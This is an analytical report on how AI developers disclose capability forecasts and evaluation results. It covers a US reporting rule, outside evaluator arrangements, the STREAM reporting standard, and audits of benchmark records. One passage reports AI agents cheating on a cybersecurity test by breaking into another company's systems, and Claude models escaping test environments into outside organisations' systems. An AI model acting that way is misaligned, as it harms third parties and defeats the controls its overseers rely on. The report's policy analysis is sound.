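The UK government focused instead on access to models. It obtained promises of "early access" from three developers in the week the proposal came out. Mulani and Whittlestone warned that this was no substitute for reports, partly because reports could provide information before a model was fully trained. Three of four developers had yet to provide promised access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

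The US government went further and proposed compulsory reporting. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to collect information on powerful models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024, then proposed regular reports that September. The proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), would require a company to notify the bureau every quarter if it planned to use more than 10^26 operations in a training run within the next six months. Large data centres would also trigger a report. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

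The bureau had to ask about planned training, security, ownership of the model's weights, and attempts to find flaws in the model. It did not have to ask about expected capability, although it could ask for other safety information. It would keep the answers confidential. Heron would have had to report its next model, but might never have had to disclose its forecast.

The proposal supports Belfield's view of the burden. The bureau estimated that the survey would take all companies combined 5,000 hours a year, and that at most 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds. That is about 333 hours each for 15 companies, or roughly two months of one person's work. *BIS rule for establishment of reporting requirements*, a comment by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, called the reports a good first step but of limited use without more context.

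The quarterly reports never began. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finalised the rule. Belfield had cited the order as an existing requirement to share information before training. He also cited European rules, which remain, and the EU's code of practice includes forecasts.

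### Risks before release

Companies usually publish a model report on the day they release the model. METR argues that this may be too late, because a powerful model can cause harm as soon as it exists. Thieves could steal its weights, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue unintended goals during training or internal use. METR compares powerful models with dangerous pathogens, which require security in the laboratory. By contrast, crash tests before sale make sense for cars because cars are mainly dangerous to people on the road.

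METR wants developers to forecast capabilities before training and avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle. At a minimum, it wants them to test for dangerous capabilities before many employees start using a model. METR doesn't argue that companies must announce every capability at once, since secrecy can help protect against theft.

In 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Claude models also got out of Anthropic's test environments and into other organisations' systems. A report published on release day could not have prevented harm during testing. A forecast might have helped if it had led the companies to strengthen their test environments, but it would not have fixed a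 badly configured one.

### What outsiders received in 2025 and 2026

Most reported cases of early disclosure involve models that developers had already trained. The outside testers of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, got results before the public did, but those results were not forecasts.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would have the same access as employees and could examine a model's alignment during training, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) noted that evaluators had no uniform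 rules to rely on when dealing with much more powerful companies.

Anthropic's first "embedded" evaluator is the consultancy Accenture, whose staff will be able to observe training and speak to employees. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against embedding evaluators that have other significant business with the developer.

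Anthropic has also agreed to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic's staff may share almost everything except user data, legal information and details of model architecture. METR will publish its analysis, and Anthropic can request redactions only in categories defined in advance.

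CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still finalising its contracts in October. OpenAI had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Evaluators who are allowed to interview staff will learn less if the staff are afraid to talk.

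None of the reported terms mention capability forecasts, so none require a company to make one. Anthropic's excluded categories don't include forecasts, so METR could presumably ask to see any that exist, but the exclusion of architecture might prevent it from checking a forecast against the model's size. A contract could require a company to give its evaluator a dated forecast before each large training run. The evaluator could then publish how far the forecast was from the result, even if the company kept the original figures private.

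## A reporting standard applied to three model reports

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a checklist of facts to report about tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers who follow it still choose their own tests, but they report the same details about each one, state what would have changed their conclusions, and predict how performance will change in the near future.

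*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, set out the first version of the standard in August 2025. The team of eight included staff from METR, GovAI, Stanford University and SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks. They started with chemical and biological tests partly because experts seem to agree more about which capability levels are dangerous there than in many other fields. They expected the standard to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

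Luca Righetti, a member of the team, had already written a checklist for analysing reports of such tests. The three lead authors expanded it separately, merged their drafts, and asked 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies for feedback. Five people then used a near-final version to score two recent model reports, and the team clarified the criteria in response to their comments.

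### What the standard requires

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a report must state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger that the test relates to; which scores would suggest that the danger is present or absent; a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions; the answer format; who or what marked the answers |
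| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact model version; the safeguards in place; the prompts and tools |
| Model performance | 3 | The average or best score; the margin of error; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion; what would have changed it; expected performance in the near future; how long staff had to consider the results before release; any notable disagreements |

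Every group except the last applies to each test, though a developer can state shared details, such as its usual prompts, in one place. The last group can apply once to the whole report.

Each criterion has a "minimum" and a further requirement for "full credit". A report gets half a point if it includes everything in the minimum, and a whole point if it also includes all or most of the rest. Otherwise it gets nothing. For the margin of error, the minimum is a measure such as a confidence interval, and full credit also requires the number of times the developer ran the test. If Heron's developer reports running a test ten times but gives no margin of error, the report gets no points for this criterion because it doesn't meet the minimum.

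McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. They use half points to credit incomplete reports that are still useful.

The information also has to be in the model report itself. If a benchmark's designers published expert scores in their own paper, a developer gets credit for them only if it repeats them, because details can get lost between documents. Anthropic published the right numbers for some of Claude Opus 4's coding results in a report on Claude Opus 4.1, but it didn't correct the original Claude Opus 4 report until four weeks later, on 2 September 2025, so anyone who read only the original during those weeks had the wrong figures.

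### Conclusions that could prove wrong

Under STREAM, it is standard to ask what result would have changed the developer's decision, as thezvi did about Mythos 5.2. At a minimum, a developer must state what results or other evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion about the model's risk. For full credit, it must also state whether it registered this interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible outside party.

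Suppose Heron's developer runs five biology tests and concludes that the model is below the company's threshold because it beat human experts on only two. This conclusion is more convincing if the developer told a government institute beforehand that beating experts on three tests would cross the threshold. If the developer chose the rule after seeing the results, it could have picked any number above two to keep the model below the threshold.

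A separate criterion applies the same idea to each test. A "rule-out" score is low enough that the model almost certainly lacks the capability, and a "rule-in" score is high enough that it almost certainly has it. In an example by McCaslin and colleagues, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. Real laboratory work is harder than the test, so a model that scores below 60% probably can't give expert advice on it, while the developer would need further tests to find out whether a model that scores above 60% can.

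A developer can get full credit for advance registration without having registered its interpretation, because the template that McCaslin and colleagues provide includes wording for admitting this. Developers can also change a registered interpretation if they acknowledge the change. This flexibility is reasonable while researchers are still learning how to interpret the tests, but it means a full point doesn't show that the developer committed itself to anything.

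### Predictions of near-term performance

At a minimum, STREAM also requires the developer to say how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months as people find better prompts and tools, and what that would mean for the level of risk. If the developer plans to release the model's weights, it must look 12 to 24 months ahead, because it can't withdraw the weights later. Full credit requires a brief explanation and a tentative prediction of when a model in the same family might reach an important threshold.

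The first prediction is about what people will get a finished model to do, and the second is about models that the developer may not have trained yet. Only the second resembles the forecasts in Belfield's proposal, but the first also matters because a model just below a threshold at release might cross it later without further training.

Developers can make either prediction in words rather than numbers. A developer can meet the second requirement by saying that its next release might be close to a threshold. Other organisations could use this as a warning, but they would have trouble judging its accuracy afterwards. The standard's sample text is more specific. It predicts that users will raise the model's performance on most chemical and biological tasks to about 1.3 times its current level within three to four months, and that the next release will reach 1.5 times the current level. A model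 that scores 40% would go to 52% and then 60%, but one that scores 80% would go to an impossible 104% and 120%, so a range of scores would be a better format.

McCaslin and colleagues credit OpenAI and Anthropic with already stating how long they expected a model just below a threshold to stay there. Such a statement can be useful for a model like OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released on 16 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, o3 did not reach the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability. But the card, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, also described OpenAI's models as "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

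In June, OpenAI executives said they expected some of o3's successors to reach the High level, but didn't give an exact date, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). OpenAI published its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) on 17 July, about three months after the o3 report. It covers a model in the same family as o3, and OpenAI treated that model as High in biology.

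OpenAI's warning was correct and gave others some time to prepare, but nobody can say whether OpenAI reached the threshold sooner or later than it expected. If the company had said in April that it expected to reach the threshold within, say, three to six months, readers could have made that comparison.

### Comparing the three reports

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They considered only public reports on models that were among the most advanced when released, from companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risks, and took one report from each company. All three reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the results show what developers chose to report without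 it.

For most tests, two analysts separately checked every criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, usually by consensus and occasionally by majority vote. Because time was short, only one analyst made the initial assessment of the Gemini report, but all three reviewed it. The team then sent each company's safety staff a summary and considered any objections or omissions they raised before finalising the scores.

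Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly or fully met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. Eight of the 16 were fully met for at least one test.

The standard has 28 criteria, but Reed and colleagues count 23, probably because some criteria are alternatives. Three apply only if people mark the answers, and another three only if a model does. Three apply only if there is a human comparison, and two only if there isn't. So 23 criteria (28 − 3 − 2) apply to a test that is marked by people and has a human comparison. Without the comparison, 22 apply. For a multiple-choice test with a human comparison, 20 apply, because neither people nor a model has to judge the answers. By the same count, a developer with ten tests could have up to 185 items to report, 18 for each test and five for the report as a whole. McCaslin and colleagues say a few sentences are enough for many of them.

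Individual tests did much worse than the combined total of 16:

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests (its highest count) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology questions, and a separate test of weapons-related knowledge (its highest count) | 5 of 19 |

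Reed and colleagues conclude that developers could improve their reports considerably by copying one another. For example, only the Gemini report gave confidence intervals for its virology results, but it left out the human scores that the other two included. But even a report that matched the best of the three on every criterion would score only 12 out of 23, with eight full points and eight half points.

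Of the seven criteria that no report met, Reed and colleagues highlight sample questions, detailed accounts of elicitation, and the evidence that would have changed a conclusion. None of the reports included a sample question, but they did give some information about the other two. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that OpenAI scored o3 on multiple-choice biology questions by its most common answer in 32 attempts, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both tested model versions without the usual safeguards. But to meet STREAM's minimum, a report must also describe how the developer prompted the model and what tools or other software the developer gave it.

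Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but didn't say how many a model would have to cross, or in what combination, to change the overall conclusion. OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally. Reed and colleagues suspect that developers prefer to weigh all the evidence together, which is hard to describe in advance. They suggest that developers publish an indicative set of results that would raise the risk level, and remain free to revise it.

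The sample is small and unrepresentative. The three reports were among the most detailed available, and other companies published too little to score or nothing at all. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists more than ten chemical and biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4 but none for DeepSeek R1. The results therefore probably overstate how well the industry was reporting that spring. All three analysts had also helped to write STREAM, so their scores show how its creators apply it. They acknowledge that reasonable people might disagree with some of the scores.

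### How a test format hid an improvement

One of STREAM's criteria covers a test's answer format and any departure from the method its designers recommend. This matters for the o3 report's results on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer from a list, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1.

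SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct statement on the list without being told how many there are. When SecureBio tested both models this way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

The single-choice version could hide this difference because it gives the same mark for partial and complete knowledge. Suppose that the test has 100 questions:

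| | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the model can identify every correct statement | 35 | 44 |
| Further questions on which it can only pick out one correct answer | 24 | 15 |
| Score on the single-choice version | 59 | 59 |
| Score on the harder version | 35 | 44 |

In this example, o3's partial knowledge has become complete on nine questions, but this does not raise its score on the single-choice version. Nobody has published a breakdown like this for the real models. Reed and colleagues suggest that the single-choice version may have been saturated, with 59% close to the highest score that models could reach on it. The o3 report also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

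The harder version can also make an improvement look larger. If each question had five statements and a model's mistakes were independent, a model that judged 81% of statements correctly would get all five right on about 35% of questions (0.81^5). At 85%, it would get all five right on about 44%, so a four-point improvement on individual statements would become a nine-point improvement on the test.

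The choice of format would also affect a forecast. A forecaster who extended the first pair of scores would expect o3's successor to score 59% again, while one who extended the second pair would expect about 53% on the harder test, up from 44%. Two points are far too few for a reliable trend, but the first pair would suggest that progress in this area had stopped just when OpenAI considered its models close to a biological threshold.

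OpenAI did state that it had used the single-choice version, and it clearly explained that it had changed another test, ProtocolQA, from multiple choice to open-ended answers. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report. The criterion is therefore more useful as a reason for developers to explain how a test's format might affect the score than as a criticism of the o3 report.

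Reed and colleagues run into the same problem when they add human scores to the Gemini results. They find that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat human experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, which readers couldn't have learned from Google DeepMind's comparison with earlier Gemini models. But on the virology test, as they disclose under their chart, the experts took the harder version and Gemini took the easier one. This difference makes Gemini look better against the experts than it would if both had taken the same version.

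### Sensitive details and outside attestation

Some information that would help readers judge a biological test could also help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues call this an information hazard. Their examples include detailed instructions for acquiring a weapon, details of critical steps in an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens. Elicitation details can also be sensitive if they show how to get around a model's safeguards or reveal a company's commercial methods.

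Developers can often publish a sensitive test question safely by redacting parts of it. In one of the standard's sample questions, McCaslin and colleagues black out the pathogen, the gene and the laboratory steps but leave the structure of the task visible. They also say how hard the question is compared with the rest of the test. A reader can see that the model had to write a detailed protocol rather than recall a fact, but can't use the answer.

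An example like this would have improved Claude Opus 4's report. Anthropic used a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons and how to make them. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions required facts, planning or detailed technical instructions. Publishing one question would have carried little risk of later models training on the test.

When redaction would remove too much, STREAM lets the developer leave information out of the public report without losing points. The developer must give the details to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and include in the report that party's statement about them, which McCaslin and colleagues call an attestation. For example, an institute might confirm that it had seen all of Heron's prompts and tools and that the elicitation followed good practice.

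An attestation is much better than silence, but readers have to trust the organisation that provides it. They need to know who paid for the work, what the organisation saw and whether it could publish criticism. SecureBio follows principles based on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and has published some of its assessments independently of the developers. SecureBio and METR, where half of STREAM's authors worked, also stand to benefit from demand for outside evaluators.

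An outside party's access also limits what it can confirm. In SecureBio's assessment of one model before its release, the model refused so many tasks in a protein design test that the refusals limited further analysis. SecureBio could compare the model with others only after correcting for them. An outside party in this position can confirm what it observed but not that the developer measured the model's full capability.

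### Good reports of weak tests

STREAM scores how fully a report describes a test, so a developer could get every point for a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the scores to judge whether a model is safe. The standard also covers only the tests a developer includes, so leaving out a worrying result would not lower the score.

The quality of the tests was a serious problem in 2025. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly saturated the publicly described benchmarks and that it was unclear what high scores meant for the real danger. Anthropic had decided that it couldn't clearly rule out the risks that require its level 3 safeguards. Epoch AI thought using these safeguards was largely justified, and that harder tests might be needed to reduce the uncertainty. Better reporting of the existing tests would have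 shown readers these limits, but it would not have settled how dangerous the models were.

STREAM's first version also leaves out two important sources of evidence. One is red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful help from a model. The other is the uplift study, in which people attempt a task with or without AI so that researchers can measure how much it helps. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A STREAM score therefore covers most of Google DeepMind's evaluations but less than half of Anthropic's.

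McCaslin and colleagues offer preliminary advice on uplift studies in an appendix. They recommend that researchers explain how they chose the task and whether they consulted experts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers such experiments in more depth. It avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies that AI improves people's performance, which the evidence doesn't always support.

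### Later versions and adoption

STREAM does not appear to have spread as its creators hoped. GovAI's web page for *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes a standard that initially covers chemical and biological benchmarks, and mentions no later version or companies that have adopted it. Other researchers have proposed broader frameworks. *EvalCards* (2025), for example, covers both capability and safety tests of general-purpose models, and would have developers report details such as the languages they tested. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a separate proposal, cites STREAM.

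Some recent model reports include details that STREAM requires. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, states that the developer ran each automated benchmark three times with a limit of 65,536 tokens per response. It also names the three models that jointly marked several biological tests. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which applies Meta's safety framework, separates public tests from private ones and notes that results varied with the instructions and tools given to the model. These details make the scores easier to interpret, but they don't show that either developer followed STREAM. A developer could show that it did by publishing a completed copy of the template with its report.

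## Audits of the public record

Reed and colleagues checked how three reports described their chemical and biological tests. Other researchers have looked for gaps in thousands of published scores, in the disclosures of 13 companies, and in the data that outside forecasters use. A blank in an audit may mean that the developer never published the information, that the auditors missed it, or that their software didn't copy it.

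### A shared format for test results

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers, released *Evaluation Cards*, a database with a public website, in June 2026. It combines about 102,000 results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

The results reach the database through Every Eval Ever, a shared data format and public collection of test records that the coalition launched in February 2026. Each record identifies the model, the benchmark, the scoring rule and the tester, and shows whether the tester is also the model's developer. It has fields for the test settings and can include the answers to individual questions. Converters translate the output of common testing programs into this format. Other results come from volunteers or from software that copies scores from web leaderboards.

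One record can contain several results. For example, a record from HELM, a suite of tests, contains GPT-4o's score of 71.3% on MMLU-Pro (a test of knowledge and reasoning), its scores on four other benchmarks, and a mean of 63.4%. *Evaluation Cards* splits this record into six results and marks the mean as a summary, so that it doesn't count as another test. The software also has to treat "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as the same model.

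Each score then gets a path with up to five levels:

- family: a group of related benchmarks, such as MATH;
- composite: a collection that presents several benchmarks together, such as the index published by the company Artificial Analysis;
- benchmark: a particular test, such as MATH-500;
- split: part of a benchmark, such as its algebra questions;
- metric: the scoring rule, such as accuracy.

The full path shows that a claimed GPT-5 score of 99.4% on MATH refers to the accuracy Artificial Analysis reported on the advanced questions in MATH-500. Readers can then see whether two scores with the same label came from the same test.

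### Four signals about each score

The website adds four signals to help readers interpret a result:

| Signal | Question | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else repeat the test? | Flag the result if the temperature or the limit on answer length is missing. Tests of agents also need the harness, the test plan and the limits on the run |
| Completeness | How well documented is the benchmark? | Calculate the share of 28 fields that contain information, with part credit for some |
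| Provenance | Who reported the score? | Label it first-party, third-party or collaborative, show whether anyone else reported one, and list any risks linked to the benchmark |
| Comparability | Do scores for the same model and test agree? | Flag them if the highest and lowest differ by more than 5% of the scale |

The temperature setting controls how much randomness a model uses when it chooses each token. The reproducibility rule doesn't require details such as the hardware or the random seed (a number that lets someone repeat the same random choices), so a result could pass and still be impossible to repeat exactly.

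The comparability rule has the opposite problem, because it doesn't account for chance. Suppose a model can answer 80% of the questions in a large pool, and two testers each draw 100 questions from it. Their scores will differ by more than five points about a third of the time, even if both run the test perfectly.

### What the database contains

*Evaluation Cards* covers 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric. Of these, 96.5% lack at least one field that the reproducibility rule requires. The limit on answer length is missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. None of the results for agents include the test plan or the limits on the run.

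Only one party reported a score for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, so most scores in the database have no second report to check them against. Results that only the developer reported are most common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) and general ones (12.5%), and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

In 181 cases, several organisations reported the same metric for the same model. Their scores differed by more than 5% of the scale in 94 of these cases (51.9%). On MATH-500, for example, three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%.

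The coalition also reports that only 7.2% of the roughly 900 model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party had any divergent metric. Many pairs presumably had no two scores on the same metric to compare, so the 51.9% figure is more relevant to how often comparable scores disagree. But that figure comes from a small and unusual set of results. On MMLU-Pro, 166 models had scores from at least two organisations, and the website flagged only six of them for disagreement between parties.

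Some of the disagreements may come from matching errors. The coalition checked samples of 200 names and found that its software identified 98.3% of models correctly, but only 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If the software treats two benchmarks as one, it can create a false disagreement. If it splits one benchmark into two, it can hide that a second party reported a score. Both the 51.9% and the 98.2% could therefore be too high.

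The coalition gives the example of Llama 3.2, which scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro in one organisation's results and 61.8% in another's. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the 41-point gap could easily arise if the two organisations tested different sizes.

The median benchmark had a completeness score of only 10.7%, or three of 28 fields, but this score reflects the database more than the benchmarks. The detailed fields come from automatically generated summaries called Auto-BenchmarkCards, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a summary averaged 93%, or about 26 fields, and those without averaged 11%, or about three. The median benchmark therefore has no summary, though its designers may have described it thoroughly in a paper that the software never processed.

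### Why developers' own results look emptiest

The database has results from both the developer and a third party for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, the basic reproducibility fields are 0.0% complete for the developers' results and 16.6% complete for the third parties' results.

How the results reach the database could explain much of this. Many third parties use testing programs that log their settings automatically, and a converter can carry those settings into the record. Developers usually publish a table of scores in a model report or launch announcement and put any settings in a footnote or appendix. If a scraper or volunteer copies only the table, the settings fields stay empty even if the developer published the settings.

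The average of exactly zero also suggests that the result reflects how the data were collected. With two basic fields for each of 180 pairs, a single filled field would typically raise the average to about 0.3%. At least one developer has probably stated a temperature or a length limit somewhere. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states a length limit, though it came out after the coalition collected its figures.

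Scraping could therefore account for anywhere from none to nearly all of the developers' missing fields. Someone could check by reading the original documents for the 180 pairs and counting how often they give the two settings. For now, the comparison is good evidence that developers don't publish settings in a form that software can easily collect, but weak evidence that they don't publish them at all. Developers could largely remove the doubt by submitting their own results in the Every Eval Ever format.

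For readers without a technical background, *Evaluation Cards* words the website's warning about a missing setting as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It would be more accurate to say that the database has no record of how the model was prompted.

### How the transparency index scores companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. A foundation model is a large model that others can adapt to many uses. The index has 34 indicators on the resources used to build a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use afterwards. The team assessed one flagship model from each company, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

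Seven companies submitted their own reports. The team compiled reports on the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people then scored each indicator separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. Finally, the companies saw their scores and could correct them or disclose more, which raised the average by 9.7 points.

That last step was valuable because searchers miss a lot. For the six companies that didn't submit a report, the agent found information on an average of 13 indicators per company that the human team had missed, and it missed information on eight that the team had found. A person still had to check the agent's findings because some only seemed relevant.

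IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Every point counts equally, so a company gets as much credit for disclosing its water use as for publishing capability results. IBM earned three of the four points for capabilities, the same as AI21 Labs, which scored 66 overall. IBM's higher total therefore doesn't mean it was the most open about capabilities.

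### Why the average score fell

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic papers that test language models, cites the fall as a sign that reporting isn't keeping up with the growing number of ways to configure a model. But the two averages cover different companies and mostly different questions.

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new to the index and averaged 21.5. The nine returning companies averaged 49.2, so leaving out the newcomers removes about half of the 17-point fall.

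The other half is a mixture of effects. Five companies from the 2024 edition had left, and only nine of the 100 indicators were unchanged. Of the rest, 55 were new and 36 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones. Some indicators became stricter. In 2024, a company could earn a point with a general description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised in post-training, the stage after pretraining. Others became easier, since companies only had to list their top five sources for each type of data. Nobody can separate the effect of the new indicators from real changes in disclosure without scoring the same companies on both sets.

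Participation also changed. Every company in the 2024 edition submitted a report, and those reports made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. Mistral didn't submit one in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points. Some of that fall may be due to the missing report rather than a decision to withdraw information.

Some companies still appear to have become less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed its flagship model's training compute (6 × 10^23 FLOP), energy use and carbon emissions, but it disclosed none of these for its 2025 model. Meta submitted reports in both years, and its score fell by 29 points. No company scored more than 85 in 2024, so IBM's 95 in 2025 was an increase of at least ten points.

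In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies, all except Midjourney, published capability evaluations, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to reproduce them. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers couldn't tell how much of a high score came from memorization. Only four companies evaluated risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could expose a company to lawsuits.

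Nine companies published a roadmap for upcoming models, features or products. This indicator is the index's closest measure of predicted capability, but a company can apparently earn the point without saying what its next model will be able to do.

Compute was one of the weakest areas. Companies earned 26% of the compute points on average. IBM and Writer earned all of the points, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Midjourney earned none. IBM estimated that its model cost $10 million in total, a small sum for a leading developer. The models that probably used the most compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates, came from the developers that disclosed the least about it.

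### Missing compute figures and outside forecasts

This is a problem for anyone outside a company who wants to predict capability from compute. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) planned to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones, but found that the public data couldn't support the analysis and audited the data instead. The audit covers 62 selected systems, with evidence up to 12 August 2026. Of the 62 systems, 27 are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private, and 35 are open-weight.

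Costa looked for an estimate of each system's training compute, usually from Epoch AI, and its 50% time horizon from METR.

| Figures available | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 0 |
| Compute only | 1 | 35 |
| Time horizon only | 19 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Every system has at least one of the figures, but only seven have both. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems lack a compute estimate, including every closed system in the sample from 2026. Even when a developer discloses nothing, outsiders may be able to estimate compute from its hardware or the length of its training run, so a missing estimate is not quite the same as nondisclosure. Costa's sources had no estimate for these 19 systems.

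To predict time horizons from training compute, a forecaster needs systems with figures for both to learn how the two are related. Seven systems are very few for this, and Costa notes that they cluster in time and weren't chosen to represent different developers or designs. A line fitted to them would also mix the effect of training compute with the effects of better data, better training methods and more compute at answering time.

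Even a perfect formula would be of limited use without the compute figures. Suppose that time horizons grow eightfold with every tenfold increase in compute, and that the latest model has a horizon of 10 hours. The forecast for its successor is 80 hours if it uses ten times the compute, but about 27 hours if it uses three times as much. A forecaster who doesn't know how much compute either model uses can't choose between the two forecasts.

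The forecaster also can't assume that the missing systems resemble the others, because compute figures are missing mainly for recent closed models, which matter most for forecasting the frontier. The developers have these figures, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and Costa acknowledges that companies' internal records may be much more complete than the public ones.

Outsiders can still make forecasts that don't need compute figures. Epoch AI's trend for its index, for example, uses release dates. But a forecast based on dates assumes that the forces behind past progress will continue at much the same rate, so it can't account for an unusually large training run or a developer that has run short of chips.

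Changes to the tests also make results harder to compare. METR replaced version 1.0 of its time-horizon tasks with version 1.1, and Costa compared the results for seven systems measured on both. A doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, with a 95% range of 2.0 to 2.6. A forecaster who joined the two series could mistake the change of test for a change in the speed of progress. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in slope would require about 31 systems measured on both versions.

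METR also supplied 52 of the 71 main measurements in the audit. Those 52 share tasks and methods, so a flaw in either could affect many of them at once, and they aren't independent confirmations of a trend.

Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, and its percentages apply only to the chosen sample. Systems with the records that the original forecast needed were more likely to be included, which helps to explain why METR's results dominate. The paper lists four systems that it left out. A different sample could produce more than seven matches, but compute figures that nobody has published or estimated would still be missing.

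### What a blank can establish

The transparency index gives the best evidence about what companies don't publish, because each company had a chance to point out anything the team had missed. However, it covers only one model from each of 13 companies, and it records whether a company disclosed something without checking whether the disclosure was accurate.

*Evaluation Cards* is far broader, but a given blank in it is harder to interpret. Its main strength is bringing conflicting scores together so that someone can investigate them. Costa's audit, the narrowest, tests whether the public data can support one kind of forecast, which neither of the larger projects was designed to do.

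The evidence is strongest on compute. Wan and colleagues examined what companies had disclosed, Costa examined what outsiders could estimate, and both found the largest gaps among leading closed models.

None of these audits reran the tests, and missing documentation doesn't show that a score is wrong. Suppose Heron's developer reports 32 in medicine without giving the temperature or the length limit. The score may be correct, but if another tester gets 45, nobody can tell whether the two used different settings or one of them made a mistake. Similarly, GPT-5's MATH-500 scores of 84.7% and 98.9% could both be correct under the conditions each organisation used.

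Independent researchers also leave out important details. Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among those whose full text they could examine, only 18.4% gave the date of the test. Of the full-text papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% specified whether reasoning was switched on. Gringras and Salahshoor say they don't know whether the missing details would have changed any result, and that finding out would require rerunning the tests.

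## One model, several scores

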